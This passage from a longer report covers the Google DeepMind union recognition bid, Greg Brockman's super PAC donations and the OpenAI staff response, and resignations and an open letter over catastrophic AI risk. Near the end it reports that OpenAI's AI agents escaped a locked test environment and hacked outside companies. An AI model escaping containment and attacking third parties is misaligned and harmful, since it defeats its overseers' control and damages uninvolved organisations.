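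Several accounts of the campaign come from publishers that support it. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) issues its own press releases. *Google DeepMind workers launch union recognition bid* appeared in the Morning Star, a newspaper of the British labour movement. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) appeared in a newsletter published by The Worker Agency, an advocacy firm. Reuters and AFP confirm the main events of May, but claims about the mood of DeepMind's managers come largely from what organisers told sympathetic reporters.

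### From 300 staff to a refusal

The Communication Workers Union (CWU) and a larger union, Unite, first organised at Google's UK business over redundancies. The CWU's *Google Workers* traces that campaign to the mass layoffs of early 2023. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records that the two unions later applied for recognition across Google UK. They had not won it by May 2026, when DeepMind said that neither it nor Google UK had a recognised union.

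At DeepMind the main grievance was military work. In ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, a DeepMind employee attributes much of the interest in organising to Google's decision in February 2025 to drop its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Press reports that April said about 300 staff formed the early core of the campaign.

A year later the CWU asked its members at DeepMind whether to seek recognition, and 98 per cent voted yes. Most accounts date the vote to April 2026, when Google was preparing to sign the Pentagon contract, though the union dated it to May in its statement.

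Only CWU members at DeepMind had voted, although headlines such as Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal* made this sound like a decision by the workforce. Nolan (2026), in Fortune's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that there had been no vote among employees in general. The union announced a percentage but not the number of ballots cast. If all 300 or so staff of 2025 had been members and had voted, 98 per cent would be 294 people, less than a third of the group the unions want to represent. Membership may well have grown since 2025.

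On 5 May the two unions asked DeepMind to recognise them jointly. The company replied that "there has been no vote to unionize", which was true of the workforce as a whole but left out the members' vote. On 19 May its leaders declined the request in a letter to John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology. According to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the company's leaders offered to continue discussions through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service, and the union welcomed the offer.

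The meetings that followed produced no agreement. Chadfield said management had "refused to come to the table" and had left the matter to personnel staff, who treated it as a box-ticking exercise. Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had "acted in good faith from the outset". Both statements come from a Wired report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that rules on recognition in England, Scotland and Wales. As of 1 December, the ballot had not yet taken place.

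### How a union wins recognition

Recognition means that an employer accepts a union as the body that bargains for a group of workers. Employers can grant it voluntarily. If they refuse, a union can seek recognition through the procedure in Schedule A1 to the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992.

1. The union writes to the employer, which has ten working days to accept, refuse or offer talks. An offer of talks opens a window of 20 working days, which the two sides can extend. This is why Muvija M (2026), in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, described Google's offer as delaying a process that could force recognition.
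2. The union applies to the CAC and names a bargaining unit, the group of workers it wants to bargain for. At least 10 per cent of them must be members. Until April 2026 the union also had to show that a majority would probably favour recognition, but the new Employment Rights Act removed that test.
3. The two sides agree on the unit, or the CAC decides it. If the unit changes, the CAC checks the union's support again.
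4. The CAC orders a secret ballot of everyone in the unit, members or not. It can skip the ballot if more than half are already members. The union wins if more people vote yes than no.
5. After a yes vote, the CAC declares the union recognised. The employer must then negotiate with it, and if the two sides cannot agree on a procedure, the CAC can impose one that a court will enforce. The employer does not have to accept any particular proposal. After a no vote, the union normally has to wait three years before applying again for much the same group.

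Unions sometimes fail the 10 per cent test. In one Central Arbitration Committee *Acceptance Decision*, a union with 132 members in a unit of about 1,120 said it had withdrawn three earlier applications, two because they described the unit badly and the third because the union had recruited too few people in the right jobs. The DeepMind unions would need 100 members in a unit of 1,000, so they should pass comfortably if most of the 2025 group are in that unit.

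Disputes over the bargaining unit can take longer. The CWU's technology branch, which organised the DeepMind campaign, also represents UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) reports that the two sides disagreed about managers, so the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November. In another case, a CAC *Validity Decision* noted that the unit had grown from 78 workers to 97 and that some union members had resigned in the meantime, so the CAC had to consider whether the union still had enough support in the larger unit.

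In two recent cases, the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) took four weeks to decide on an application covering security and reception staff (*Acceptance Decision*, 2026) and eleven weeks to decide on a joint application by two unions (a separate *Acceptance Decision*, 2026). At that pace, its first decision on DeepMind would come roughly between mid-December and late January. Any dispute over the bargaining unit, and the ballot itself, would come later.

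The Employment Rights Act also made the ballot easier to win. Before April 2026, at least 40 per cent of the whole unit had to vote yes, which meant at least 400 people in a unit of 1,000. Now the union needs only a majority of those who vote, so 251 yes votes are enough if 500 people vote. The organisers told Steinhorn that they hope more than half the office will vote.

### 1,000 or 1,200 staff

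Reports differ on how many people the union would represent. The CWU puts the number at "over 1,000 workers" at the London offices, Nolan at around 1,000, and Bot Mutiny at roughly 1,000 in "product-focused roles". Steinhorn writes that the union would negotiate for 1,200 employees and that the London office has 1,200 people.

The two figures are compatible if the CWU's is a minimum, or Steinhorn may have counted the whole office while the application covers only certain jobs in it. The wording about product-focused roles suggests the second explanation, but the CAC has not yet decided the bargaining unit. Neither figure is a count of union members.

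### The new right of access

Employers have long had to give a union reasonable access to workers once the Central Arbitration Committee orders a recognition ballot. Since 30 October 2026, unions have also had a legal right to enter workplaces to recruit before any ballot. Employers that keep refusing access risk fines of up to £500,000.

The first union to benefit at Google was Prospect, a rival to the DeepMind organisers. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google agreed on 2 November to let Prospect talk to its UK staff in person and online, including at its King's Cross headquarters. Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. Google has more than 7,000 staff in the UK, so Prospect is recruiting from a much larger group than the DeepMind organisers are.

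An access agreement only gives a union permission to recruit, and does not require the CAC to reject another union's application. If Google had recognised Prospect as the bargaining union for DeepMind staff, the CAC would normally have had to reject the CWU and Unite's application, because the procedure does not let one union displace another.

### What the organisers want

The unions are asking Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its pledge not to build weapons or surveillance tools. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Gizmodo reports that they want stronger protection for whistleblowers too. The employee writing for ZNetwork also wanted assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

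On the contracts, Google says it supports national security as part of a "broad consortium" of companies. A spokesperson gave logistics, cybersecurity, translation for diplomats, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure as examples. The company also said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". An engineer who trusted that assurance could support all the listed work and see no need for the union's first demand.

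The right to refuse would be a much smaller concession, because Google could keep every contract and staff who want to do defence work could continue. It would directly relieve objectors' feeling of complicity. The organisers told Steinhorn that they want to be able to withdraw from work on technology that might let governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance.

A right to refuse would be easiest to apply to an engineer whom Google assigns to a military customer. Like Turner's framework, it would do less for researchers who improve Gemini for every customer. They would have to refuse to work on Gemini at all, and Google is unlikely to promise to keep employing anyone who does that. To help them, the right would need to come with something like the ethics body, which could examine how customers use the model.

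### Can bargaining reach the choice of customers?

Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind argues staff can negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. In May the company described the request it had refused as one "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday".

This is close to correct as an account of what a union can compel. Schedule A1 defines collective bargaining as negotiation about pay, hours and holidays. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* had used the same words in asking staff to support bargaining. If DeepMind's employees vote for recognition, Google will have to discuss their salaries but can decline to discuss its work with the Pentagon.

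But nothing in the Act stops Google from discussing the Pentagon. Employers and unions can agree to bargain over anything, before or after the CAC makes its declaration. The right to refuse is the most promising subject for bargaining, because the parties could write it into employment contracts. A union could also offer to accept a smaller pay rise in exchange for it. Google could reject the offer, and staff who care more about pay might object.

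Recognition also gives a union some rights outside those three subjects. An employer planning 20 or more redundancies at one establishment must consult a recognised union, and this duty would partly meet the demand about automation. The law offers no comparable support for the demands for a weapons pledge and an ethics body.

The organisers therefore depend on pressure for most of what they want. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff had never had "very direct" leverage, and had instead worked by pointing out problems and making controversial projects too costly to continue. The researcher hoped a union might win staff a place in ethics reviews, or even on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. By this reasoning, recognition is meant to give staff an organisation that managers must keep meeting, whereas earlier petitioners at DeepMind could not get even a meaningful answer.

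### Research strikes

In May the CWU said its campaign included "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. The New Arab's *UK-based Google AI workers launch union bid over use of tech* (2026) described these as an option workers were considering. Staff had apparently not held one by December. Liguori, who was part of the union effort before resigning, told Steinhorn, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

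Liguori argued that systems like Gemini need constant maintenance and that companies "cannot afford strikes". Employees also told Steinhorn that DeepMind worries about losing scarce researchers and has avoided layoffs for years. A strike would let researchers put pressure on the company, because they are hard to replace, without anyone having to resign. But DeepMind has roughly 6,000 staff worldwide, and colleagues in California could keep working on Gemini. A short strike in London might delay some research without customers noticing.

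Staff don't need a recognised union to strike, but British law protects a union that organises a strike only if it ballots its members and the strike concerns a trade dispute, which is roughly a dispute with the employer about the workers' own jobs. In 1977 a broadcasting union planned to stop the BBC transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa because of apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled in *BBC v Hearn* that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that the dispute might have qualified if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

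The House of Lords later limited that idea. In *Universe Tankships v Monrovia* (1982), Lord Cross said that a union could not turn a quarrel unconnected with employment into a trade dispute just by demanding a contract term about it. A strike to make Google stop working with the Pentagon would therefore be legally risky. A strike for a right to refuse would have a better case, since it would concern what Google can order its own employees to do. This right would require the least of Google, and it may also be the safest demand for staff to strike over.

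### Staff who oppose the union

Hewett said that DeepMind had "consistently listened to both those seeking to unionize and those opposed". This is almost the only public mention of the opponents, and it doesn't include their reasons. Some may prefer to negotiate their own pay, since people with rare skills can often do that well. Others may approve of defence work. A recognised union bargains for everyone in the unit, so it would represent an engineer who believes democracies need Gemini even while campaigning against contracts that the engineer thinks are right.

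Employees told Steinhorn that management had at first argued that unions were undemocratic. That objection had some force in May, when only union members had voted, but it would have much less after a secret ballot of the whole bargaining unit. Opponents will need to vote in that ballot, because abstaining no longer helps to defeat a union, as it could under the old 40 per cent rule.

The organisers cannot be sure of winning. Staff at Rockstar, the maker of the Grand Theft Auto games, voted against a recognition deal in November (Kerr, 2026, *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*). Few technology workers anywhere belong to unions. Steinhorn cites US figures that put membership in computing and mathematical jobs at 3.7 per cent.

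DeepMind's organisers want to give staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in the UK a model to follow. One organiser told Steinhorn that AI workers in the United States seem more concerned about the risk of human extinction than about military contracts, and that this might lead them to organise too. A union formed over this risk in the UK would face a similar problem to DeepMind's, because British bargaining law doesn't cover the pace of AI development or the choice of customers.

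## Political donations by OpenAI's president

In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna gave $50 million to two super PACs. One supports President Trump, and the other campaigns against politicians who want strict AI laws. Some OpenAI staff wanted those laws. They questioned executives about the donations, and several gave their own money to the other side.

### Sums given and sums pledged

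The Brockmans each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC that supports Trump. The money arrived on 12 September 2025 and was the largest contribution of the second half of that year, according to Briefly's *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift*. The couple supplied almost a quarter of the $102 million that MAGA Inc. raised in those six months, a total reported in Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, calculated that MAGA Inc. got 96 per cent of its funds from donors who gave $1 million or more.

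In the same year, each of the Brockmans gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC for the AI industry, according to a filing reported by NOTUS, a Washington news site. Leading the Future had said the couple would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did not give the second half.

| Recipient | Pledged | Given | When |
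|---|---|---|---|
| MAGA Inc. | no pledge reported | $25 million | September 2025 |
| Leading the Future, first half | $25 million | $25 million | 2025 |
| Leading the Future, second half | $25 million | nothing | expected by the end of March 2026 |

Press reports use the $50 million figure both for what the Brockmans gave to the two super PACs and for what Leading the Future said they would give to it alone.

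### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and announced more than $100 million in backing. Its other main donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Each had given $25 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

The group wants one set of national AI rules to override state laws. In its launch statement, quoted in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), it promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI. It supports candidates of both parties through two affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission. A sister organisation, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to disclose its donors.

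Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. Josh Vlasto, one of the two people who run Leading the Future, is also a spokesman for Fairshake. Such a group can influence politicians without spending against them. The journalist Molly White, who tracks technology money in elections, argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear that it will target them next (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

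Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, which imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. In June 2026, Bores narrowly lost a Democratic congressional primary to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores, and groups that favour AI safeguards spent more than $19 million for him, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Because his supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, its spending can at most partly explain his loss.

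Some of the group's methods were also unpopular. In May the journalist Taylor Lorenz revealed that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's warnings about China. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, of the watchdog group the Midas Project, later linked the organisation to anonymous social media accounts. One mocked people who fear AI, and another posed as such a person and posted violent rhetoric. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Build American AI admitted an outside vendor was behind several such accounts.

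### Brockman's reasons

Brockman explained the donations to Wired in February 2026. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*, he sees himself as an apolitical founder and is spending more on politics because public opinion is turning against AI. In a Pew poll from September 2025, 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. Brockman thinks AI will have more impact than anything humanity has made, and said that "getting that right and making that benefit everyone" matters most. He also told Wired that the donations served OpenAI's founding mission, according to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the company.

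If AI can do as much good as Brockman expects, and public hostility might stop it, then supporting politicians who favour AI is a reasonable use of his money. Many people in the industry also think that fifty different state laws would slow development without making anyone safer. This reasoning explains his gift to Leading the Future better than his gift to MAGA Inc. The Trump administration has favoured light regulation of AI, but money for the president's super PAC also supports the rest of Trump's programme.

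### The letter on immigration enforcement

In January 2026, the month federal agents killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti, technology workers published an open letter urging their chief executives to oppose the administration's immigration enforcement. The letter renewed attention to the gift to MAGA Inc., though it was not about AI policy. On 26 January, Field (2026) described the gift in *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor* as the latest of many examples of technology executives courting the administration.

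The signatories wanted executives to use their influence against a policy, but Brockman had donated money to support the president responsible for it. He made the donation four months before the killings. When Wired asked him about the killings, he declined to comment directly and said that "AI is a uniting technology". His reply gave employees no indication of whether he regretted the donation.

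### Why a private gift can trouble staff

Brockman's stake in OpenAI gains value when its staff build better models. An employee who objects to his donations can therefore feel complicit in them, although the link is weak. Anyone who works for a company enriches its owners, and few people think this makes them responsible for how the owners spend their money. If OpenAI staff were entitled to a say in Brockman's political spending, he would presumably be entitled to a say in theirs.

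The objection is stronger here because Leading the Future campaigns over laws that would bind OpenAI, and Brockman still helps run the company. A safety researcher who thinks AI needs outside regulation may conclude that some of the wealth their work creates is funding efforts to prevent it. Bruce Freed, who heads the Center for Political Accountability, told Fearn that boards should consider the risk to a company's reputation when an executive's donations overlap with its regulatory interests.

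The donor and the company are also hard to separate in practice. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. The New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer remarked that when executives give in a "personal capacity", a company can disown the donation or take credit for it, whichever is convenient. Obsolete quotes both. Some OpenAI staff disagreed with Kasten. A well-known employee who posts as Roon wrote that the super PAC and the company's policy team held "entirely opposite views on certain issues".

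### Questions to executives and the June statement

In May 2026 employees raised concerns with OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles politics and lobbying. One employee told Transformer that at a tense meeting that month, staff pressed Chris Lehane, the team's head, to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future. Employees also objected to some of OpenAI's own lobbying, including its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. OpenAI then dropped its support for that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. Staff objections may have contributed, but Transformer's reporting shows only that the change came after them.

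On 28 May, Brockman publicly denied that OpenAI funded the super PAC and said the money came from him and his wife, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. On 1 June, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded political committee. It said that staff were free to donate in a personal capacity, that it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations", and that "no outside political group" spoke for it. OpenAI also criticised astroturfing (disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one). The statement did not mention MAGA Inc.

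The statement satisfied some of the staff who had complained. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with it and added, "personally I really dislike a lot of things I've heard about LTF". Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, was pleased that staff could now show it to congressional aides. Both thought the group was doing harm in OpenAI's name and that a public correction might limit it. Brockman's earlier gifts and the group's plans had not changed.

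### Chris Lehane's part in setting up the group

Nobody disputes that Lehane was involved at the beginning. The Wall Street Journal reported that he, Brockman and an Andreessen Horowitz executive took part in the first conversations. OpenAI says he was "consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" but has no current involvement. The June statement did not mention his early role.

Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane chose Vlasto to help lead the group. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. According to a critic quoted by Obsolete, the two men had worked closely on Fairshake, which Lehane helped create when he was at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. This makes the report plausible, but it is still second-hand.

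It is unclear whether OpenAI now has any say over the group. On 3 May Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, wrote to Transformer that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had ever funded any part of the network, and OpenAI said the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI.

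Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. NOTUS found that Leading the Future had transferred $5 million to Build American AI by the end of 2025, so some of the Brockmans' money could have reached Leamer's organisation indirectly. This cannot be confirmed or ruled out from election filings, because Build American AI keeps its donors secret. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its part in creating Leading the Future. The public evidence supports a milder criticism, that OpenAI told its staff the truth about its direct donations but omitted what its chief lobbyist had done.

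Obsolete suggests that OpenAI's statement was meant mainly for its own staff. On this view, OpenAI benefits if its researchers don't feel responsible for the super PAC, even if nobody in Washington believes the company and the PAC are separate. No document shows that executives reasoned this way, but OpenAI did issue the statement soon after staff had asked for one.

### The second $25 million

About ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack. In the message, which the New York Times obtained and Stan quotes, he said he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become such a distraction for people there. He and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public did not learn of this until 30 September.

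Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, uses internal Slack messages to credit staff with the reversal. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, attributed it to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Brockman's message supports these accounts, since the only reason he gave was the effect on the company and its people. He had also said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

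Staff pressure may not be the only reason Brockman cancelled his second payment to Leading the Future. The group had expected the money by the end of March, so it was already late when staff confronted Lehane in May. Brockman may have had his own doubts before then, or he may have been responding to the criticism that followed the January reports. Even so, staff pressure probably had more effect here than in the dispute over the Pentagon contract, where OpenAI kept the deal and revised a clause. Cancelling a personal donation cost OpenAI no revenue and did not affect any customer.

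Brockman's decision did not undo the harm that objectors saw in the first payment. By the time it became public, Bores's primary was over and Leading the Future still had tens of millions of dollars.

### Guardrails Alliance

In July, Wired reported that seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who want tighter safety rules for frontier labs. Its founders created it partly to counter Leading the Future. Fearn identifies four of the donors:

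- Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society, gave $200,000.
- Gabriel Wu, another researcher, gave $5,000.
- Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, both alignment researchers, gave $5,000 each.

Guardrails Alliance said at least three more employees would appear in later filings. Wolfe donated even though he had welcomed OpenAI's June statement disowning the super PAC. He apparently still wanted to oppose the super PAC himself.

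Cerón Uribe, who gave the fullest explanation for donating, told Wired that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it produced rules that made AI companies answer for what they do. The choice to give was "easy", he said, since Guardrails opposed Brockman and other very rich people in the industry who did not want AI regulated. He also gave $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores, and smaller sums to three candidates. His donations totaled at least $428,000.

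Leading the Future replied that it supports federal rules and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation. It later endorsed the RAISE Act despite having spent millions against the law's co-author, which gives this claim some support. Build American AI also endorsed SB 315 in Illinois, but only after the bill had passed, when it had little to lose by doing so.

The employees could not match Brockman's donations. Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by 30 June, roughly a hundredth of Leading the Future's total. The employees' $215,000 is poor evidence of how widely staff shared the main donor's view, because more than nine-tenths of it came from that one person and people who agreed with Brockman had little reason to add to his $25 million.

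Donating had an advantage over the protests staff tried at Google. The donors openly opposed their president, kept their jobs, and tried to influence the outcome themselves instead of asking an executive to act. OpenAI had defended Brockman's gifts by saying that employees may donate as they wish, which made it hard for the company to object to theirs. Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, took the donations as a sign that staff felt able to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders". But few employees can spare $200,000, and a $5,000 gift to a super PAC is mostly a public show of support.

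### Political giving at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the employees who donate support the same side. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, compared federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. In May 2026 Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a group that supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. Five Anthropic employees together gave it $2.2 million. A committee that Public First funded became Bores's largest backer.

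| Donors | To groups that favour AI safeguards | To Bores's campaign | To Scott Wiener's campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees | $2.2 million to Public First, $790,000 to Dream NYC | $254,000 from 45 people | about $200,000 from 34 people |
| OpenAI employees | $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, $200,000 to Dream NYC | $86,000 from 16 people | $93,000 from 17 people |
| Google DeepMind employees | $250,000 to Public First | not given | about $19,000 from four people |

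Wiener, a congressional candidate in San Francisco, had written a California bill to regulate AI labs, and OpenAI's leaders opposed it. Alex Turner gave at least half of the DeepMind money Wiener received.

The filings show no sign at Anthropic of the political mismatch between leaders and staff that appeared at OpenAI. But they do not support Mission Local's description of Anthropic's workers and executives as "walking in lockstep", because most employees gave nothing and, in several cells of the table, a single gift accounts for much of the money.

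Anthropic as a company has also backed Public First, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), whereas OpenAI says it has given nothing to any such group. An Anthropic employee who thinks strict AI laws would slow useful research, or protect large labs from smaller rivals, would have a more direct complaint than Brockman's critics had, because the company itself is paying. No such employee appears to have protested in public. Anyone who did would disagree with both management and the colleagues most active in politics.

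### The November 2026 elections

AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept calculated that Leading the Future and Public First had together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Bores in a single race.

The defeat of Bores was Leading the Future's clearest success, but the group gained little in policy because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores told The Intercept he thought all the spending had helped draw attention to AI. Public First had spent about $15 million on a losing candidate in the same race.

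Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First, which had an interest in saying so, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Democrats won both houses of Congress that year, and most of the Republicans whom either side supported in close races lost.

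The combined record of the cryptocurrency and AI industries was even worse. White (2026) reported the next morning, in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, that the side their super PACs supported had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. Cryptocurrency groups supplied most of the super PACs' money, so the count doesn't show how Leading the Future did on its own.

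Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left, somewhat less than the Brockmans had given it.

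## Resignations and an open letter over catastrophic risk

The OpenAI employees who gave money to Guardrails Alliance wanted outside rules for frontier labs because they thought AI could become dangerous. Since 2024, some researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have resigned over the same danger. Unlike staff who object to military work, they often have employers who agree with them about the risk. When more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter about the risk in July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too. An engineer who opposes a Pentagon contract can try to persuade a manager that it is wrong, but persuasion is little use to a researcher whose manager already fears that AI could kill everyone and carries on because rivals would.

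### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, a large promise, as Lawfare noted, because computing power is OpenAI's main expense. Jan Leike, who led the team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, a couple of days after Sutskever. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI then split up the team and moved its members to other groups.

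Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had quit in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He also refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left. New York Magazine later interviewed him and seven other former lab employees. Huxiu's *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (2026), a Chinese account of those interviews, reports his view that OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to everyone, agreeing with them and then doing nothing. Alex Turner described a similar experience at Google two years later.

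By August, at least eight more researchers had left OpenAI, including Jeffrey Wu and the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune. Leike and Wu joined Anthropic, a competitor, which Wu has since left. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on a two-year leave at OpenAI, stayed after his team broke up. He wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he had decided to spend his remaining months there "simply doing my best for AI safety", for example by helping the company introduce watermarking, a hidden signal that marks text as AI-written.

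Steven Adler, another safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and thought the labs were stuck in a "really bad equilibrium", where even a careful lab must speed up because others can cut corners. No chief executive could solve that problem alone, whereas OpenAI's leaders could have changed the priorities and budget that Leike had complained about.

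### February 2026: two resignations and a dropped pledge

Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes his two-page letter, in which he wrote that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises and that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He planned to leave the industry and perhaps take a degree in poetry.

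His remark about values comes close to describing moral distress. But Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that he did not specify why he was leaving. He therefore identified no particular decision that Anthropic's managers could defend or reverse, or that colleagues who shared his unease could contest.

In the same month, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). The case for removing it is that such a pledge binds only the company that makes it. If Anthropic stopped while OpenAI and Google continued, dangerous models might still appear, and Anthropic would have less influence over them. In June, four months later, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause,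 as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports.

The case against is that a pledge to pause matters most when competitors are pressing ahead, because without competition a company loses much less by stopping and hardly needs a pledge. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision among their reasons, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Employees who had joined because of the pledge also had grounds to feel betrayed in Jonathan Shay's sense. Sharma named no decision, so it is impossible to tell whether the February one contributed to his leaving.

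Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on 11 February with a guest essay in the New York Times, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." She objected to advertising in ChatGPT. People tell the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and careers, and Hitzig called these conversations an "archive of human candor", ABC15 reported. She feared that advertising would push OpenAI to maximise the time people spend with ChatGPT, as it had pushed social media companies to do with their products. CNN (2026) quotes her warning that the technology could manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

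A defender of advertising could answer that it funds a free service many users could not otherwise afford. Press reports grouped Hitzig with Sharma because they left in the same week, but her case is closer to the disputes over contracts, because OpenAI could drop advertising regardless of what its rivals did.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two disclosures in the summer made the fear of losing control more concrete. In June Anthropic said that Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a locked test environment. Axios reported that the agents had reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI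 models.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They concluded that the world "may need the option to buy time". They asked only that the US government support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

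The signatories wanted the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", as *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) paraphrases their request, but they did not ask anyone to do so. They also did not specify the tools, which would involve both the technical problem of checking whether a rival has really stopped training a model and the political problem of deciding who may order it to stop. This vagueness probably made it easier for people with different views to sign.

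All 1,134 people who signed on the first day worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The total had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about the letter on 2 August. The site gives one overall count and lists twenty prominent signatories first:

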